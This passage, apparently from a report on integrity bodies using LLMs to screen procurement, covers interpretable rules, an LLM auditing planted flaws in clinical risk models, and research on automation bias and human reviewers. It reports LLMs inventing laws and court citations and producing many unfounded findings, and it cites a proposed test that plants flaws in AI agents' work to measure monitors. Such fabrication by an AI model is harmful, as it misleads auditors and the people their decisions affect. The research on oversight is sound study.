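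The difference may be much smaller, though. Closed models generally lead on broad tests of ability, but in AuditFraudBench's fraud classification task, GPT-5.5 beat the open Qwen3 8B with reasoning by only three answers out of 295, well within the margin of error. This is only one task, so an office has to compare the candidates on its own reference set. If they are about equally accurate, the open model is the better choice because it allows interpretability work and lets the office keep a fixed version and store the raw reasoning.

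A system's weights may add little if the main question is how it behaves. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, asked an LLM to describe two small neural networks by querying them, with or without access to their weights. Its descriptions reproduced 94.7% of the variation in the networks' scores without the weights and 95.1% with them. These networks had at most a few dozen artificial neurons, so the result may not carry over to LLMs. But the name-swap test on the town's file, which answered the most important question, also needed no weights.

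### Using a model simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, opposes trying to find better explanations of opaque models for high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 article, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, she argues that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always agreed with the model would be equivalent to it. She also argues that simple models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-defined variables.

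Liu and Yang's data fit her second argument. They trained four kinds of model to predict what happened to stroke patients from 25 facts recorded at the start of a trial. For death within six months, the logistic regression had a ROC-AUC of 0.794, compared with 0.792 for boosted decision trees and 0.789 for a neural network, so using an opaque model would not have improved the predictions. The same could well be true of a procurement risk score based on the number of bidders, the deadline and the price.

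A tender specification doesn't come as 25 variables, so somebody or something has to extract them first. An LLM could do this and leave the decision to a readable rule, such as:

1. The specification requires a plant within a maximum distance.
2. Fewer than three plants lie within that distance.
3. At least one other plant is close enough to deliver hot asphalt.

If all three statements are true, the system raises an alert. The LLM extracts the distance from the specification, and the other facts come from a register of plants and an engineer's estimate. For the town, the distance is 30 kilometres, one plant lies within that distance, and four more could deliver in time. The rule with these figures filled in explains the alert completely and faithfully, and the town can dispute each figure. The winning firm's name has no effect unless it changes the distance the LLM extracts, which a tester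 can easily check.

The drawback of this design is lower recall. Suppose a region's tenders contain 100 restrictive clauses, and the office has written rules that cover 70 of them. If each rule needs four facts and the LLM gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right for about 81% of those 70 clauses. If every extraction error led to a miss, the rules would catch about 57 of the 100. An LLM that judged the clauses directly with 90% recall would catch 90, including kinds of restriction that nobody had anticipated.

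The office can use both rules and an LLM. An alert from a rule includes an explanation, but an alert from the LLM alone is only a lead, and an auditor still has to find the grounds for it. When auditors keep confirming the same kind of lead, the office can write a rule for it, which adds to the part of the system that people can read.

If the LLM has to fill in a fact that contains the difficult judgement, such as "requirement disproportionate: yes or no", the decision is as opaque as before. The rule should use facts that two clerks would almost always extract identically from the same page.

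### Using an LLM to explain another system

Many integrity bodies already have risk scores that are hard to read, and an LLM might be able to explain them. Liu and Yang tested this in November 2026 on the stroke models. They took eight sound models and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age.

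GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could query a model with any patient data but received only the predictions. Neither the prompt nor the tool revealed that anyone had planted flaws. A program judged the answers by rules the researchers had set beforehand.

The LLM found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so this amounts to 23 of 24 flaws, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. The LLM missed the smallest of the reversed effects. A script the researchers wrote for this task found all 24 flaws, but they knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of known risk factors. The LLM had no such list, although its prompt named the three kinds of problem to report.

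The LLM also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failures described something real but too small to pass, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that the researchers could not find in the model. The LLM listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on sound models. When it found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first, but a user who doesn't know whether a model is flawed cannot rely on that, because in the runs on sound models the first problem on the list passed the check only 6 times.

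An audit office could use the same method on a procurement risk score. Suppose the LLM's description of the score includes a jump when a contract exceeds €140,000. The office can score 1,000 past tenders twice, with the contract value set just below and then just above that amount, and see whether the score jumps. A program can check every such claim before an auditor reads it. An LLM that reads whole tender files is much harder to examine this way, because its input is thousands of words instead of a few dozen variables.

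An accurate description of a score can still mislead, because the patterns in the score may not hold for new cases. The LLM also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the sound models, and only 11% of them held for patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of variables. If an LLM reports that a risk score treats recently founded firms in coastal towns as especially risky, the report may be accurate, but the pattern may be an accident of the cases used to build the score. The office would need to test the pattern on later contracts before telling auditors to look harder at those firms.

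## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Integrity bodies often respond to concerns about LLM errors by saying that a person makes the decisions. Bulgaria's audit office says this about ODIS, and Pakistan's competition commission says it about its system for detecting bid-rigging. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a "human in the loop" is also becoming the default safeguard in US rules on government AI.

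Any office can meet an assurance of human review if it only requires an official's signature. The review protects suppliers and the public only if reviewers reject false alerts and notice the cases the system missed, and an office can test whether they do both.

### What reviewers have to achieve

In the earlier screening example, the system raises 900 true alerts and 4,950 false ones, and misses 100 cases. Suppose the reviewers uphold all the true alerts.

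| Share of false alerts rejected | False alerts upheld | Share of upheld alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,980 | 69% |
| 90% | 495 | 35% |
| 99% | 50 | 5% |

Reviewers who reject 60% of the false alerts uphold more than twice as many false alerts as true ones. Even if they reject 90% of the false alerts, more than a third of the alerts they uphold are false.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of reviewers, as it is of the system, because someone who rejects every alert unread is right 85% of the time. The office needs to measure both the share of false alerts that reviewers reject and the share of true alerts that they uphold. If they also reject 10% of the 900 true alerts, only 810 of the 1,000 violations remain flagged.

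Reviewers who see only alerts never open the files of the 100 missed cases, so however careful they are, they can't raise recall above 90%. They can also miss problems in the files they do open. If the alert on the town's tender mentions only the clause about the asphalt plant, a reviewer who checks only that clause won't notice that the 12-day deadline is also too short.

### How professionals respond to wrong outputs

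Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. People follow incorrect advice (errors of commission) and miss problems the machine did not flag (errors of omission).

The most relevant recent experiment, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), tested 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food assistance in Los Angeles. They answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

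The suggestions helped overall. Caseworkers got 49% of the questions right alone and 76% with the most accurate chatbots. But wrong suggestions made them less accurate than they would have been without help. On the 35 questions used for this comparison, the control group was right 38% of the time, and a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points. On the four easiest, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%.

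The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, and they followed suggestions about as often whatever the chatbot's quality. An office therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to notice when the system gets worse. Even with a perfect chatbot, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right, because they rejected many correct suggestions.

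An auditor with the tender file and four hours should do better than these caseworkers, who were asked not to look anything up and typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question. More than a third of them also failed an attention check.

Researchers disagree about how far expertise protects people from automation bias. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli et al.) says that the bias affects experts as much as novices and seems to get worse as the machines improve. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it in studies where experts did their usual kind of work. Many of the studies that found a strong effect used online workers with little reason to check anything.

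Two medical experiments suggest that expertise helps reviewers catch errors, but that experts still miss some. In the first, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

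In the second, pathology experts estimated whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that they changed it in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 give a bias rate of 7%, which understates the risk when the advice is wrong, because the 560 assessments include ones where the advice was right.

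Errors in legal texts can also get past a first reading. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. This number does not give a failure rate, because some filings came from people without a lawyer and nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed in time. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), LLMs wrote judgments for the entrance exam of Poland's procurement appeals board. The judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the expert jury, but closer reading revealed laws that did not exist and real provisions applied to the wrong points.

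There is little direct evidence about auditors. Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* but have not yet reported results. Other researchers found the opposite of automation bias, according to their account for the Illinois society of certified public accountants (ICPAS, 2026). Auditors who had just reflected on their weakest skills discounted a specialist's sound advice if it relied heavily on AI, but no longer did so after reflecting on their strongest skills. The same reaction could lead reviewers to dismiss correct AI alerts.

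Results from real workplaces are more encouraging. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child-protection referrals in Northampton County in a randomised evaluation. Supervisors who saw an algorithm's risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded risk scores in the middle of the range.

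The Northampton result shows that people with a score can make better decisions than people without one. It does not show how often they caught a wrong score, and a number is easier to doubt than a well-written legal argument. The experiments with planted errors measure more directly how often people catch errors, but under artificial conditions, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes as a weakness of oversight research in general.

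### Whether explanations help reviewers spot errors

An explanation could help a reviewer by giving her something to check, or mislead her by making a wrong alert more convincing. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 evaluators who screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale. Both groups with AI made better decisions than those who worked alone. Adding rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions.

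The effect was strongest for recommendations to reject an idea. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the rationales led evaluators to follow mistaken rejections and discard good ideas. In an audit office, a persuasive explanation of why a contract is lawful could similarly lead a reviewer to close a file that contains a violation.

Three other experiments measured how often people followed a wrong output with and without an explanation.

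| Experiment | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, no links to sources | 78% | 83% |
| Kim and colleagues, with links to sources | 68% | 77% |
| Warren and colleagues, evidence beside the output | 36% | 39% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists | 31% | 30% |

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 members of the public on factual questions chosen because most people got them wrong. The comparison between the columns therefore matters more than the high percentages, which are no guide to how auditors would perform. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 online workers decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim. The small difference in that study's row could be due to chance.

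*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 radiologists on 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 did best, and were right 12 percentage points more often than those without an LLM. In the paper's table, they followed wrong diagnoses no more often than radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. However, radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications followed a wrong first suggestion 80% of the time when its justification was also wrong.

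This is weaker support for explanations than it seems. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step, so the result for wrong diagnoses comes from only four cases. It was right in 75% without the steps, so the two groups received advice of different quality. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect, although this also removed cases where help might have mattered most.

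*Trusting the Tool* concludes from earlier research that explanations help mainly when the reader can easily check them, which would explain the results. A radiologist can compare each step of an explanation with the image. An auditor can check the 30-kilometre requirement in seconds, but she is more likely to accept "few firms can meet this condition" unchecked, because the file does not show whether it is true.

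Reviewers can also catch errors by noticing contradictions in an explanation. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants accepted 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it was inconsistent. Contradictions will become less useful for catching errors if newer models produce fewer of them but still give wrong answers.

### Five ways to improve the review

Researchers have run fairly direct tests of having reviewers judge a file before they see the output, and of showing them sources. The evidence is less direct for planting known errors, limiting the caseload and recording why reviewers agreed with the output.

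Asking people to decide before they see an AI system's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) cites a 2021 study in which people working with an AI system did worse if they saw its answer and rationale before trying the problem themselves. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, requires reviewers to make their own assessment first, then shows it beside the AI's. Deciding first is not a complete remedy, since the pathology experts also made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 right answers.

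A reviewer whose queue contains only alerts knows what the system concluded before she opens a file. The audit office should therefore mix in contracts without alerts and hide which ones the system flagged. Reviewers may then also find cases the system missed. Reviewing contracts this way takes longer than checking a clause the system cited, so the office may have to limit it to a random share of the queue.

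Sources help only if people read them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68% when there was no explanation, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. Warren and colleagues put the evidence in the same window as the verdict, and 64% of their participants opened both documents for every claim. Explanations reduced the share who opened everything from 83% to between 55% and 57%. An office could therefore show the clause first and the LLM's argument only after the reviewer has recorded what the clause requires.

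An office can measure how vigilant its reviewers are by planting false alerts among the real ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI developers, in which testers hide flaws in the work of AI agents and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the staff. It compares this to the way clinical laboratories have to analyse samples with known results without knowing that they are being tested.

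Suppose an office plants 100 false alerts and reviewers reject 70. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so reviewers would wrongly uphold between about 1,000 and 1,900 of the 4,950 false alerts the system produced itself. The planted alerts should be mistakes the system has made before, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. The office also needs to plant some true alerts, or a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Someone has to remove the planted alerts before they lead to a letter to a supplier.

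Planting errors measures reviewers' vigilance and may improve it if they learn what they missed, since feedback was part of what helped in the earlier labelling experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose programs contained defects that caused no visible failure. They resolved 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second.

A smaller caseload gives reviewers more time to check each alert. An office with 7,000 hours for reviews has 72 minutes for each of the 5,850 alerts, but a proper review takes four hours. With the stricter threshold from the earlier example, it would have 1,690 alerts and enough time to review them all properly. If rushed reviewers reject 60% of false alerts and unhurried ones reject 90%, the number of false alerts they uphold falls from 1,980 to 99. But the system misses 300 cases instead of 100.

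That improvement is not guaranteed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made the experts' errors larger but not more frequent. Extra time also helps only if reviewers use it to check. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* reports that social workers who use AI transcription tools told researchers they spent anything from a few minutes to hours checking the results.

Many forms let a reviewer accept an alert with one click but require a written reason for rejecting it, which makes agreement easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An office can remove the difference in effort by requiring written reasons for both decisions. The experiment did not test that remedy, and a reviewer could get around it by pasting in the LLM's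 own argument. To prevent this, the form could require at least one relevant fact that is not in the alert, such as the number of asphalt plants within range.

### When the human role is too thin to count

These measurements also matter in law. After the SCHUFA ruling, a score that an official relies on heavily may itself count as an automated decision, even if she signs the final document. *Automation bias in public administration* argues that the legal distinction between "fully automated" and "human" decisions is untenable. But while the distinction exists, an office may have to show that its officials really make the decisions.

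*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests some warning signs: an official who never overrides the system, who overrides it apparently at random, or who approves its recommendations faster than anyone could check them. An official who closes 200 alerts in a seven-hour day spends about two minutes on each, which is hardly enough time to open a tender file and find the relevant clause. For the most serious decisions, the paper suggests requiring officials to give their own reasons.

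The override rate is harder to interpret, because an official may agree with most alerts because most are true. A better test measures how much an alert changes officials' decisions about the same file. Suppose an office gives each of 100 harmless contracts to two officials, only one of whom sees a false alert. If officials report a violation in 40 of the contracts when they see an alert and in 5 when they don't, the alerts raise the rate of false reports by 35 percentage points. The SCHUFA judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, but an office with a gap that large would struggle to argue that its officials reach their own conclusions.

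An official also needs the power to act on what she finds. In the humanities grants case, DOGE reportedly overruled the acting chair.
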